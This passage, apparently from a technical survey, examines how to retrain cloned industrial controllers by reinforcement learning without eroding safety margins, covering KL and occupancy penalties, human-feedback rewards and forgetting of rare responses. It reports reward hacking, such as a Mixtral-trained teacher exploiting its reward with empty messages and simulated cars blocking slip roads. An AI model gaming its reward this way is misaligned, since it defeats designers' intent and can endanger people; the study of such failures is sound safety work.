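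Writing the constraints was difficult too, because the facility managers had never had to list them before. Sometimes the constraints conflicted and left no permitted action. Several times, the old controller took an action that the new one would also have chosen if a constraint hadn't prevented it. The team worked with Trane to relax such constraints. Relaxing a constraint makes sense when it is a mistake, but it can also remove an operator's safety margin if nobody remembers why the margin was there.

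The team used hand-written rules, rather than the learned model, to choose how many chillers to run. Chillers shouldn't switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the model's horizon was only 15 minutes, so it couldn't account for whether the plant would soon need a chiller that was about to be stopped.

The design also produced a margin automatically. Ten networks predicted each constrained measurement, and the controller added one standard deviation of their predictions before checking an upper limit, so it stayed further from the limit when the networks disagreed. Like SARSA's margin, this one protects against a weakness in the learner and should shrink as that weakness does, because the networks' predictions should move closer together as they learn from more data.

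The new controller had little chance of learning the old controller's habits from the data. Luo and colleagues had about ten times as much data from Trane's rules as from their own controller, but the rules varied their actions too little to show what each action did. The model learned some relationships only when the team left those data out. A useful habit in the old data would therefore carry over reliably only if it was also in the constraints or the hand-written rules.

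The controller learned to save energy by using a disagreement between temperature sensors. The water leaving the plant had an upper limit of 45 °F (7 °C), which the controller checked with a main supply sensor. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher, so the controller learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the main sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was over the limit. The invented reactor's operators hold the feed steady when two thermometers disagree.

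### Savings that leave the margin alone

A data centre in China saved energy without running hotter. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms. It replaced PID loops of a kind that operators tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating, and it used 14 to 21% less cooling energy per unit of server energy. It never broke a safety or operating limit in more than 2,000 hours of operation, including the 25 °C limit on the aisles that supply cold air.

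In a two-day comparison, the cold aisles were slightly cooler under the controller than under the PID loops. The controller mostly slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves a little more. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so slowing a fan by 10% cuts its power use by about 27%. Coordinating all the cooling units also made temperatures more even. Training can't be expected to reduce a safety margin when better coordination increases the reward more than running hotter does.

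The reward helped to protect the margin as well. For each cold-aisle sensor it deducted a multiple of

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature and ρ is the threshold. This charge rises smoothly instead of starting at the threshold. With temperatures in degrees, it is still 45% of its threshold value one degree below the threshold, but only 1% five degrees below. It therefore holds a margin of a few degrees quite well and a large one badly. To keep the invented reactor 10 °C below a threshold of 200 °C, the multiplier would have to be about 22,000 times the profit per degree. Putting the threshold at 192 °C would be much easier.

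Zhan and colleagues also penalised departures from the logged actions during training, and smoothed the controller's output by averaging its last five actions. These choices may explain the absence of violations as much as the reward does. On a small test rig with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, two other learning methods saved energy but exceeded the temperature limit. The new method stayed within it, even when the team made the penalty on cold-aisle temperature five or ten times larger. The larger penalties had little effect on energy use, at least on this rig.

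The evidence from other data centres is thinner. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training offline in a simulator, because a policy learned online might break service requirements or let equipment overheat. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment hasn't kept pace with the algorithms. Engineers can tell whether a saving used up safety margin by comparing the distance to each limit before and after. The same check would be useful for the steam savings from ENEOS's distillation controller.

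### Cloned building controllers

Gnu-RL comes closest to the full sequence of cloning followed by on-policy learning. Chen and colleagues first trained it to imitate an existing controller from that controller's logs. They then trained it further with PPO while it controlled the airflow to a 20 m² conference room. Over three weeks, it reduced cooling demand by 16.7% compared with the existing fixed schedule and kept the temperature closer to the setpoint.

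This is good evidence that a cloned controller can keep learning on real equipment without losing control of the variable it is supposed to track. It is much weaker evidence about safety margins, because people chose the setpoint and the worst likely outcome was discomfort for the occupants. The logs also came from an automatic controller, so they contained no rare human responses that further training could erase. Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, also used behaviour cloning for a controller in a real building.

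*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later attempt to use Gnu-RL in an occupied house in Indiana. The original version proved unworkable there, so the team used a modified one, also pre-trained by imitation. Over a month, it used 22% less energy than the existing controller, while a model predictive controller in the same house saved 20%. But the learned controller caused modestly more discomfort, and the predictive controller did better once the team adjusted the savings for comfort.

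Safety margins raise the same reporting problem as comfort, though comfort isn't a safety behaviour. If the reactor's owners see only that profit has risen, they can't tell whether the controller runs the reactor better or has just moved it closer to 200 °C, so they need to see the hazard margin alongside the profit.

### Asking people which run is better

The facility managers who couldn't quantify how bad a violation was might still have been able to choose the better of two runs. In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) built a reward from such choices for a simulated penicillin reactor. The controller had to produce as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while keeping the concentration of microorganisms, or biomass, at or below 3.7 mol/L so that they had enough oxygen. It started as a neural network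 that imitated a model predictive controller, and the network was deliberately trained to leave room for improvement.

An expert compared pairs of ten-minute segments, and the team turned some of the expert's habits into automatic rules. For example, a segment that broke the biomass limit lost to one that didn't. The resulting 2,133 comparisons trained a second network to score each step, so that

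P(segment 1 preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two segments. Gerold and colleagues then trained the clone further by DDPG, using this learned reward, a hand-written reward with a penalty for violations, or the sum of a hand-written and a learned part.

In 100 test runs of 150 steps, the original clone broke the biomass limit three times. The best controller from each of the three types of reward never broke it. The clone's average production score was 96.4, and the best controllers scored 106.8 with the learned reward, 108.9 with the hand-written one and 110.1 with the combined one. The predictive controller scored 116.2. The best controller for each reward was chosen from a group of 25, and scores varied by about 20 points between starting conditions, so these results don't establish which reward is best. They do suggest that an expert's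 choices can replace a hand-written penalty for a limit the expert can see.

Segment length mattered a great deal. The table gives the results for the three best controllers in each case. The last row shows a method that skips the reward and adjusts the policy directly towards the preferred segments.

| Feedback | Average production scores | Violations in 15,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5-minute segments | 101.7, 99.2, 94.1 | 0, 0, 0 |
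| 10-minute segments | 106.8, 106.5, 103.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 20-minute segments | 111.5, 109.2, 101.4 | 283, 171, 0 |
| A mixture of all three | 108.4, 108.3, 108.2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 10-minute segments, no reward | 112.2, 111.3, 109.7 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

With short segments, the learned reward began to fall slightly before the biomass limit, which left a small safety margin. In longer segments, the expert could see that more biomass led to faster production later, and often preferred it. The reward then favoured high biomass too strongly, and two of the three best controllers exceeded the limit. The longer segments made the feedback less safe until the team mixed in shorter ones, which showed more clearly where the limit was.

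The method without a reward scored highest because its policy ran slightly above the biomass limit. The policy behaved much like the predictive controller, which runs at a high biomass concentration, but small errors pushed it over the limit. In the best-scoring case, the average violation was about 0.4% of the limit. A slightly larger safety margin in the runs it learned from would have covered that error, but nothing led the predictive controller to keep one.

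The comparisons also need to cover the mistakes a controller might make. If they leave some out, the learned reward is open to reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Some controllers in this study got stuck feeding too much sugar or other substrate, which slows growth. Gerold and colleagues included runs from those controllers so that the learned reward would discourage overfeeding.

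None of the comparisons involved a rare equipment failure, but experts can supply information about such failures that the data lack. On the invented reactor, an expert could prefer a run at 190 °C to one at 196 °C because of what would happen if the pump failed, even though it fails in neither run. If the expert chooses the cooler run nine times out of ten, its learned score should be higher by ln 9, or about 2.2. When the learned part is added to a profit reward measured in dollars, the hotter run earns $10 more over ten minutes. The learned part then has to be about 12.2 higher for the cooler run, to cancel the extra profit and still reflect the expert's preference.

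Comparing segments only works if the expert considers that the pump could fail. If nothing goes wrong in either ten-minute segment, the hotter run looks better because it earns more. Engineers could add a simulated pump failure to the end of each segment, so that the expert sees the cooler run peak at 198 °C and the hotter one at 204 °C.

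## Penalising departure from the cloned policy

A reward protects only against the hazards its designers included, but the clone also has habits that nobody listed. Engineers can try to keep all of these habits by penalising the controller for behaving differently from the clone. They usually use a *KL penalty*, which grows as the new policy's action probabilities move away from the clone's. Chatbot developers commonly use one when they train a language model further by reinforcement learning.

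### What the penalty allows in one decision

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a clone π₀ and a new policy π in the same state, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The sum runs over the possible actions. KL is zero when the two policies match, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If Q(a) is the value of action a and β is the price of one nat, training looks for the policy that maximises

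Σ π(a)Q(a) − β KL(π‖π₀)

The solution is

π*(a) = π₀(a) e^(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for Q(a) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the last term depends on π, and it costs nothing when π equals π*. Over many decisions the same formula holds in every state, as long as Q counts later penalties as well as later rewards.

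The new policy therefore multiplies each of the clone's probabilities by a factor that depends on the action's value. Suppose β is $300 on the invented reactor, and cutting the feed in an upset loses $600 of production. The operators cut it in 90% of upsets, or at odds of 9 to 1. If the reward ignores trips, the odds fall to 9e⁻², and the controller cuts the feed in only 55% of upsets. If β is $100, the controller cuts the feed in only 2% of upsets.

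An action with zero probability under the clone keeps zero probability, however valuable it looks. But few clones give any action exactly zero, so engineers who want a zero have to build it in. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a method for problems with a limited number of states, in which the clone's probability for an action is (N(s, a) + 1)/(N(s) + A). N(s) is the number of log rows for state s, N(s, a) is the number of those in which operators took action a, and A is the number of possible actions. The reactor's operators had 2,400 chances to raise the feed above 194 °C and never did. If the options are to raise, hold or lower the feed, this clone raises it with probability 1/2,403. With β at $300, the controller would raise it half the time if doing so seemed worth about $2,300 more than the alternatives. If the log had held only ten chances, about $750 would have been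 enough.

### A small KL can hide a large change in risk

For a clone with a normal distribution, the formula gives a simple result. If the reward rises by g for each unit of the action, the new policy is also normal, with the same standard deviation σ and a mean that has moved by

gσ²/β

Suppose the reactor's controller chooses a temperature setpoint for each ten-hour run, and the clone's setpoints have a mean of 188 °C and a standard deviation of 3 °C. Each extra degree earns $10 an hour, or $100 per run, so g is 100. There are 876 runs in a year.

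| β | Mean setpoint | KL per decision | Setpoints above 200 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no further training | 188 °C | 0 | One in 36 years |
| 900 | 189 °C | 0.06 | One in 9 years |
| 300 | 191 °C | 0.5 | About one a year |
| 100 | 197 °C | 4.5 | About 139 a year |

With β at 300, the mean moves by only 3 °C and the KL is 0.5, but setpoints above 200 °C become about 43 times as frequent. KL averages the log of the probability ratio, weighted by how often the new policy takes each action, so changes in the tail of the distribution barely affect it.

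The penalty also doesn't keep a fixed margin to the trip. If the product's price doubles and engineers leave β unchanged, g doubles and the mean moves by 6 °C instead of 3 °C.

### Habits that operators share

The movement is proportional to σ², so the penalty preserves a habit better when the operators agree on it. With g at 100 and β at 300, a setpoint that operators chose with a standard deviation of 1 °C would move by a third of a degree, while one with a standard deviation of 3 °C would move by 3 °C.

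Agreement among operators is only a rough guide to how important a behaviour is. If half the crews aim for 186 °C and half for 190 °C, each with a standard deviation of 3 °C, a clone that fits one normal distribution to all of them has a variance of 13 instead of 9. The mean can then move by 4.3 °C. The crews may disagree because some of them take a pump failure more seriously. If so, the penalty is weakest on a margin that matters a great deal. The penalty also preserves bad habits that operators share, such as overfilling the tower at Texas City.

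The main proven benefit of this kind of penalty is faster learning. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* shows that the number of trial runs needed to find a near-optimal policy falls roughly in proportion to the number of expert demonstrations. The proof assumes the expert is already close to optimal for the reward. If the reward contains only profit, operators who deliberately hold a 12 °C margin are far from optimal.

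### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty measures distance from the clone, not from the operators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, prove that a policy can be close to an imitator that is close to a person, yet infinitely far from the person. At the feed valve, for example, the operators never raise the feed above 194 °C and the clone does so once in 2,403 chances, so the KL from the operators to the clone is only 0.0004. A controller that behaves exactly like the clone incurs no penalty, but the KL from the controller to the operators is infinite because the controller sometimes does something they never do.

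Cloning can't easily remove this gap because it makes the operators' actions likely under the clone. The guarantees in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* likewise bound the KL from the expert to the clone. The penalty uses KL in the other direction, which depends on the probability the clone gives to actions the operators would have avoided.

Cohen and colleagues then argue that the gap is widest in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the operators' behaviour and gives more weight to explanations with shorter programs. The argument has four premises:

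1. In a situation the log doesn't cover, a careful imitator has to give some probability to actions the operators would never take, because nothing in the log rules them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them much more likely.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, since "do whatever earns the most" is a short instruction.
4. The imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

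Suppose the reactor has never used feed from a particular supplier. The proof pairs each explanation of the operators' behaviour with another that matches it until that feed arrives and then maximises profit. Both fit the log equally well, so the imitator can only give the second less weight, by a factor of 2 for each extra bit in its program. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, a controller can follow the second explanation with a total KL of about 21 nats from the imitator. The controller with β at 300 accumulates that much in 42 decisions, or about 17 days.

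A longer log hardly helps. As the log grows, the simplest event that has not yet occurred becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Replacing KL with total variation, which adds up the absolute differences in probability, is worse. Under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximise the reward become more likely, even if the clone is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

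### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an older language model. They had Mixtral write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward was based on how positive the student's replies were, as scored by another model. A fixed penalty per token (a word or piece of a word) was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter or so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They instead gave the teacher a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens.

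The trained teachers often sent empty messages. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long run of empty turns scored well. Starting the run used much of the teachers' budget for departing from Mixtral's predictions, but after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used very little. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more turns into the conversation.

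A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the original model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just said "I didn't want to bother you." So the trained teacher probably differed more from real people than from the model that imitated them. Another language model compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89%.

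The experiment supports the premises about imitators and about reinforcement learning exploiting them. It doesn't show that high-reward policies are simple in general, because silence happened to be simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not an ideal imitator. One important difference between a chatbot and a plant controller is that the chatbot's conversation so far acts as a memory, which kept the penalty for continued silence low.

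A plant clone that receives its own last action as an input has a similar memory. Suppose a copycat clone keeps the last setpoint 95% of the time. A controller that jumps to 196 °C incurs one penalty for the jump, then only 0.05 nats per decision for staying there. With a clone that lacks that input and chooses afresh around 188 °C, a mean of 196 °C would incur 3.6 nats per decision. Engineers should therefore check the total KL over a long run as well as the average per decision.

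### Asking for help when the explanations disagree

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps only the explanations that are plausible enough given the log, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder as its probability of asking a person for help.

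Suppose two explanations of how the reactor's operators behave remain plausible in an unfamiliar upset. One gives them a 90% chance of cutting the feed and a 10% chance of holding it, while the other gives 20% and 80%. The pessimistic imitator has a 20% chance of cutting the feed, a 10% chance of holding it and a 70% chance of calling the supervisor. If either explanation rules out raising the feed, the imitator never raises it.

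If the pessimistic imitator keeps the true description of the operators among its explanations, it never gives an action more probability than the operators would. A KL limit measured from this imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the operators. The imitator also asks for help less often over time, because the cube of its probability of asking, summed over all future steps, is finite.

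Nobody can yet build this imitator for a realistic problem. An ensemble of separately trained clones is the obvious approximation, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every important explanation. The method also needs somebody free to answer, and operators may well be busy with an alarm flood during an unfamiliar upset.

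### Clones that become falsely certain

Neural clones often have the opposite fault from the ideal imitator. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that a clone's predicted standard deviation can shrink almost to zero in states far from its training data, where it should be least certain. Training a network to fit the demonstrations closely does nothing to make it predict a wide spread elsewhere.

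For two normal policies with the same standard deviation σ, the KL is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Suppose the standard deviation of the clone's predicted coolant moves at 197 °C should be 1% but is 0.05%. If a controller moves the valve 1% further than the clone on average, the penalty should be 0.5 nats but is 200. This pulls the controller strongly towards the clone's guess in a state the operators almost never handled. If the guess is to leave the valve alone, the penalty discourages the response needed to correct the upset.

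Rudner and colleagues showed this effect in simulated walking robots. They used a reference policy whose average actions achieved 60% of the best possible score, kept those actions fixed, and changed only the policy's variance. As the variance shrank, the penalty and the training updates became very large, and the learned policy's score stopped improving or fell sharply.

Their solution was a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predicted variance grows with distance from the data. In a test with a simulated hand opening a door, all the reference policies had the same average actions. The policy trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded nearly every time, while policies trained with variances from neural networks reached a 20% success rate at best, then got worse. Neither using ensembles of networks nor setting a minimum variance fixed the problem. The result for ensembles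 is a further reason for caution about using one as a pessimistic imitator.

The Gaussian process speeds up learning by weakening the penalty in unfamiliar states, which encourages exploration there. That suits a simulated hand but protects a reactor poorly. If the clone predicts a standard deviation of 10% at 197 °C instead of 1%, the same reward slope can move the valve 100 times as far. A clone whose predicted spread correctly widens in unfamiliar states therefore needs something else to limit the controller there, such as a call for help. Engineers can find out which fault their clone has by comparing its predicted spread in ordinary rows with its spread in simulated upsets that the operators never faced.

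### Penalising where the plant goes

A controller can choose nearly the same actions as the clone and still bring the plant to a quite different state. Suppose the reactor's clone adjusts the coolant valve every minute, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and opens it by an extra 0.025% on average for each degree above 188 °C. If a controller always opens the valve by 0.15% less than the clone would, the reactor will settle at 194 °C, where the clone's extra opening offsets the 0.15%. The KL between the controller's actions and the clone's is only 0.045 nats a minute, but the temperature has risen by two standard deviations, and the KL between the old and new temperature distributions is 2 nats.

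This is the case for penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) developed such a penalty from a definition of reward hacking. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For the reactor, the base policy would be the clone, the proxy would be profit, and the true reward would also include the damage from a pump failure.

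They tested this in several simulators. In one, a few self-driving cars influence traffic on a motorway. The proxy is average speed and the true aim is short journeys for everyone. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars trying to join waited indefinitely. In another, a controller gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy gives the cost of treatment more weight than the patient's health. In the third, a controller sets lockdown rules during a pandemic, and the proxy leaves out the political damage they cause.

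The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no further training | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on states and actions visited | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.73 |
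| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 | −11.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed training on the proxy alone. In the traffic test, penalising actions worked nearly as well as penalising occupancy. In the glucose test, the action penalty did not improve on the base policy, while the best occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. Each slightly smaller dose had looked harmless on its own, but over thousands of steps these doses took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. None of the penalties in the table improved the pandemic policy much.

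The χ² (chi-squared) penalty is the average ratio of new to old visiting frequency, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio instead, so it reacts much less to states that become far more common. When setpoints above 200 °C become 43 times as frequent, the logarithm is only 3.8.

### What the occupancy penalty guarantees

Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If ΔR and ΔP are the changes in true and proxy reward, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy, then

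ΔR ≥ (1/r)[ΔP − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

The result covers policies that visit only states and actions the base policy also visits. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have risen. The paper also proves that no penalty on action probabilities, from a very broad family that includes KL, can give such a guarantee in general.

Suppose r is 0.8 on the reactor, profit depends only on temperature, and the controller keeps the operators' standard deviation of 3 °C. The right-hand side is then positive for any rise in mean temperature up to about 4 °C and highest at a rise of about 2.5 °C. This gives a stopping point, which a reward for profit alone doesn't have.

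Estimating r is difficult. The pump never failed while the log was being recorded, so profit and true reward would be identical in the data. Engineers would estimate r as 1, and the penalty would disappear. But if they include the earlier pump-failure charge of $3.17 for each minute above 192 °C, the correlation between profit and true reward over the operators' readings is slightly below zero. Profit is then not a proxy by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

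Occupancy penalties also do little to preserve rare responses. If the reactor has 40 upsets a year, and the controller decides whether to cut the feed during one minute of each, never cutting it raises χ² by about 0.0007, while running 3 °C hotter raises it by 1.7. Engineers can give upsets more weight by computing a penalty on states replayed from the log.

Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the occupancy ratio with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this network got too little training, so the penalised policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never did. More training reduced these visits considerably. In the pandemic and glucose tests the network detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues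 suspect that it may miss rare events, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

They also point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty using the true reward, which wouldn't be available in real use. The results in the table are therefore best cases. Their own method assumes only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy, and trains the policy against the worst reward consistent with that correlation. It did better in the worst case and was competitive on the true reward. It needs a value for r, which they chose by trying several and comparing worst-case scores.

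### When no penalty weight works

A single penalty weight can favour good changes over bad ones only if the bad changes are further from the clone or earn less. Suppose one controller steadies the reactor's temperature to a standard deviation of 1 °C and runs it at 190 °C, which keeps the 10 °C margin it needs. Another stays as unsteady as the operators and runs at 191 °C, which leaves only 9 °C of the 12 °C margin it needs. The unsafe controller earns more profit and is closer to the clone, with a KL divergence between temperature distributions of 0.5, compared with 0.88 for the safe one. (The χ² divergences are 1.72 and 1.76 respectively.) No weight can therefore make the safe controller score higher. The penalty applies to any difference from the clone, including the extra steadiness that made the safe controller an improvement.

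Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked how often this happens in four small grid games. For each game they compared a cautious starting policy, one that exploited a flaw in the reward, and one trained on the true reward. They then looked for any occupancy penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward highest. They repeated the check with ten training runs, two measures of divergence and two ways of turning learned values into a policy.

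In a game about collecting diamonds instead of rocks, no run had a suitable weight in any version. In the other three games, the share of runs with a suitable weight varied by version, from 0% to 60% in one, 0% to 30% in another and 40% to 100% in the last. These are tiny problems, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' larger simulators some weight did improve on the base policy. But the reactor example needs no unusual assumptions, so tuning the weight may not always solve the problem.

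Opryshko and colleagues screen experience instead. When the reward for a step differs from what the controller expected, their method trains two temporary copies of the controller, one with that step and one without. It keeps the step only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well on the controller's current estimate of value. The method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four games and in three simulated robot tasks, though training on the robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

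The screen works when the flaw in the reward is new, such as a faulty sensor that suddenly adds a bonus, but only if the current estimate already ranks the bad behaviour lower. On the reactor, an estimate trained on profit already favours higher temperatures, so the screen would let the controller learn to run hotter.

### Repairing the reward instead

The clone can also help identify flaws in the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy reward, show people its runs beside runs of a reference policy, and ask which are better. A network then learns a correction to add to the proxy, and the process repeats. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run, since many flawed rewards score bad behaviour too highly. It leaves the proxy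 mostly unchanged where the ranking was right.

The tests covered the traffic, glucose and pandemic problems and a grid game. In the first three, the reference policies were clones of human driving, expert insulin treatment and real pandemic measures. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy in all four tests, and matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*. The clone didn't have to be good, because it served only as a comparison, and even a random reference policy worked.

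For the reactor, this would let the controller keep the steadier temperature without being penalised for it, while a correction lowered the score of runs with too little margin. But it would preserve only the habits whose loss people noticed, whereas a penalty on departures also covers habits that nobody has thought about. The people in these tests were simulated by a program that chose between complete runs using the true reward, with some random error. The tests therefore didn't include the mistake a supervisor could make by forgetting about the pump.

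A repaired reward can also fail when training runs longer than it did during the repair process. In the glucose test, this eventually made the policy worse. Engineers who retrain a controller on a repaired reward should compare its new runs with the clone's again before trusting it.

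## Starting on-policy learning without forgetting rare responses

A controller can lose a rare response even when the reward favours it. Straight after the handoff, the policy learns from current plant operation, which is nearly always normal running. The invented reactor has 40 upsets a year, so there is about a 90% chance that the first day of training contains none. In that case, the policy trains on 1,440 minutes of normal running and gets no examples of cutting the feed. Those updates can still alter its response to an upset, because the same network controls both.

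### Damage in states the policy isn't visiting

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, call this *forgetting of pre-trained capabilities*. They divide a task's states into those the policy visits early in training and those it reaches only later or rarely. The policy uses the same network weights in both groups, so training on the first can make it worse in the second. They describe two situations in which this happens.

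In a *state coverage gap*, the policy starts out performing well in rarely visited states but hasn't learned the common ones. The reactor's controller would have this gap if engineers trained it only on records of upsets and left it to learn normal operation on its own. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy starts as a slightly inaccurate copy of an expert who performs well in all states. Its small errors keep it in the common states, and while training corrects those errors, the policy gets worse in the rare ones. A controller cloned from a plant's full log is more likely to have an imperfect cloning gap.

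The damage may barely lower the total reward. In a two-state example from the same paper, an agent earns 0.99 for each step it stays in the first state, and 1 for moving to the second state and for each step it stays there. The best policy moves at once and earns a discounted total of 10. If the starting weights are very slightly off, training leads to a policy with only an 8% chance of moving at each step. That policy earns 9.93, so the agent loses less than 1% of its reward even though it has largely stopped taking the right action in the first state.

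### Tests on games and a robot arm

The largest test used NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a clone trained on 115 billion moves played by AutoAscend, a hand-written program that plays the game well. They trained the clone further with a version of PPO, either alone or with one of three protections against forgetting.

One protection penalises changes to the weights that matter most to the clone's behaviour. The other two penalise the KL divergence from the clone to the new policy, but in different states. *Replay* measures it in stored states from the expert's games, while a *visited-state penalty* measures it in the states the new policy reaches. (This KL runs in the opposite direction to the usual penalty on the reward, so it grows without limit if the new policy completely drops an action the clone takes.)

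| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, no further training | 5,218 | Not given |
| PPO from random weights | 776 | 1.06 |
| Clone, then PPO alone | 647 | 1.02 |
| Clone, then PPO with a penalty on weight changes | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Clone, then PPO with replay | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Clone, then PPO with a visited-state penalty | 10,588 | 2.66 |

PPO alone cut the clone's score by 88%, leaving it slightly worse than a policy trained without expert data. With the visited-state penalty, the score rose to twice the clone's original, a record in 2024 for a neural network playing this character.

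The policy trained with the visited-state penalty had the higher average score, but replay better preserved a skill that was rarely needed. NetHack has a side branch called Sokoban, where the player solves puzzles by pushing boulders into pits. Solving them brings no immediate reward but unlocks equipment that helps later. To test this skill, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games at the point where AutoAscend entered the branch and let each policy continue from there. The policy with the visited-state penalty had difficulty keeping the skill because it never reached Sokoban early in training, so the penalty didn't cover those states. Replay included the puzzles throughout training and preserved the skill.

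The other two tests created a state coverage gap on purpose. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the policy first learned to play from the seventh room onwards, then trained on the whole game. Its success rate in that room fell considerably while it was learning the earlier rooms. The rate began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the policy reached the room again, but never returned to its original level. With replay, the success rate stayed close to the original throughout.

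In the robot test, a simulated arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object round a wall, in that order. The policy started with a 100% success rate on the last two tasks and no training on the first two. After 100,000 steps of further training, its success rate on the final task had fallen to zero. Over the whole run it did no better than a policy trained from scratch, but with replay, the policy completed all four tasks 80% of the time. The visited-state penalty failed in both tests because it kept the policy close to the clone's actions in unfamiliar states, where those actions were useless.

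Several variations on the robot test help to explain the cause:

- When the familiar tasks came first, the policy forgot nothing, so further training is harmless to a skill that the policy keeps using.
- A longer wait made forgetting worse. On a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch and 1 means succeeding from the start, plain training scored 0.18 on the final task with one unfamiliar task beforehand and 0.00 with four. Replay scored 0.93 and 0.97.
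- Larger networks were not reliably safer.
- Replay still worked with only 100 stored states instead of 10,000, though performance dropped further at the start.

### Does on-policy learning protect these responses?

Researchers who train language models reported in 2025 that on-policy reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training on new examples. A likely reason is that a policy learning from its own outputs doesn't have to change as much to master the new task. On-policy learning doesn't protect behaviour in states the policy never visits, because its own data contain nothing that would correct a change there. The NetHack and Montezuma policies trained with on-policy methods and forgot badly. The robot arm policy, which trained with the off-policy method SAC, also forgot.

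None of these tasks involves an industrial plant, so applying the results to one is an inference. This kind of forgetting requires only a shared network and a long stretch of training without the rare state, and a plant controller would have both. The controller might still forget less than the NetHack clone did, because an accurate clone has fewer errors to correct in normal operation. But a reward for profit would keep changing its behaviour in normal operation even after those errors were corrected.

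A forgotten response is likely to be harder to recover on a plant. The Montezuma policy was getting better at the game, so it reached the seventh room again and could relearn what it had lost. A reactor controller that gets better has fewer upsets, so it has fewer chances to relearn how to respond to them.

The controller may also forget how to respond to upsets that look very different from normal running. In another robot test, the unfamiliar tasks were the familiar ones with every sensor reading shifted by a constant. A shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused the policy to forget the original tasks completely.

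### A reactor with two states

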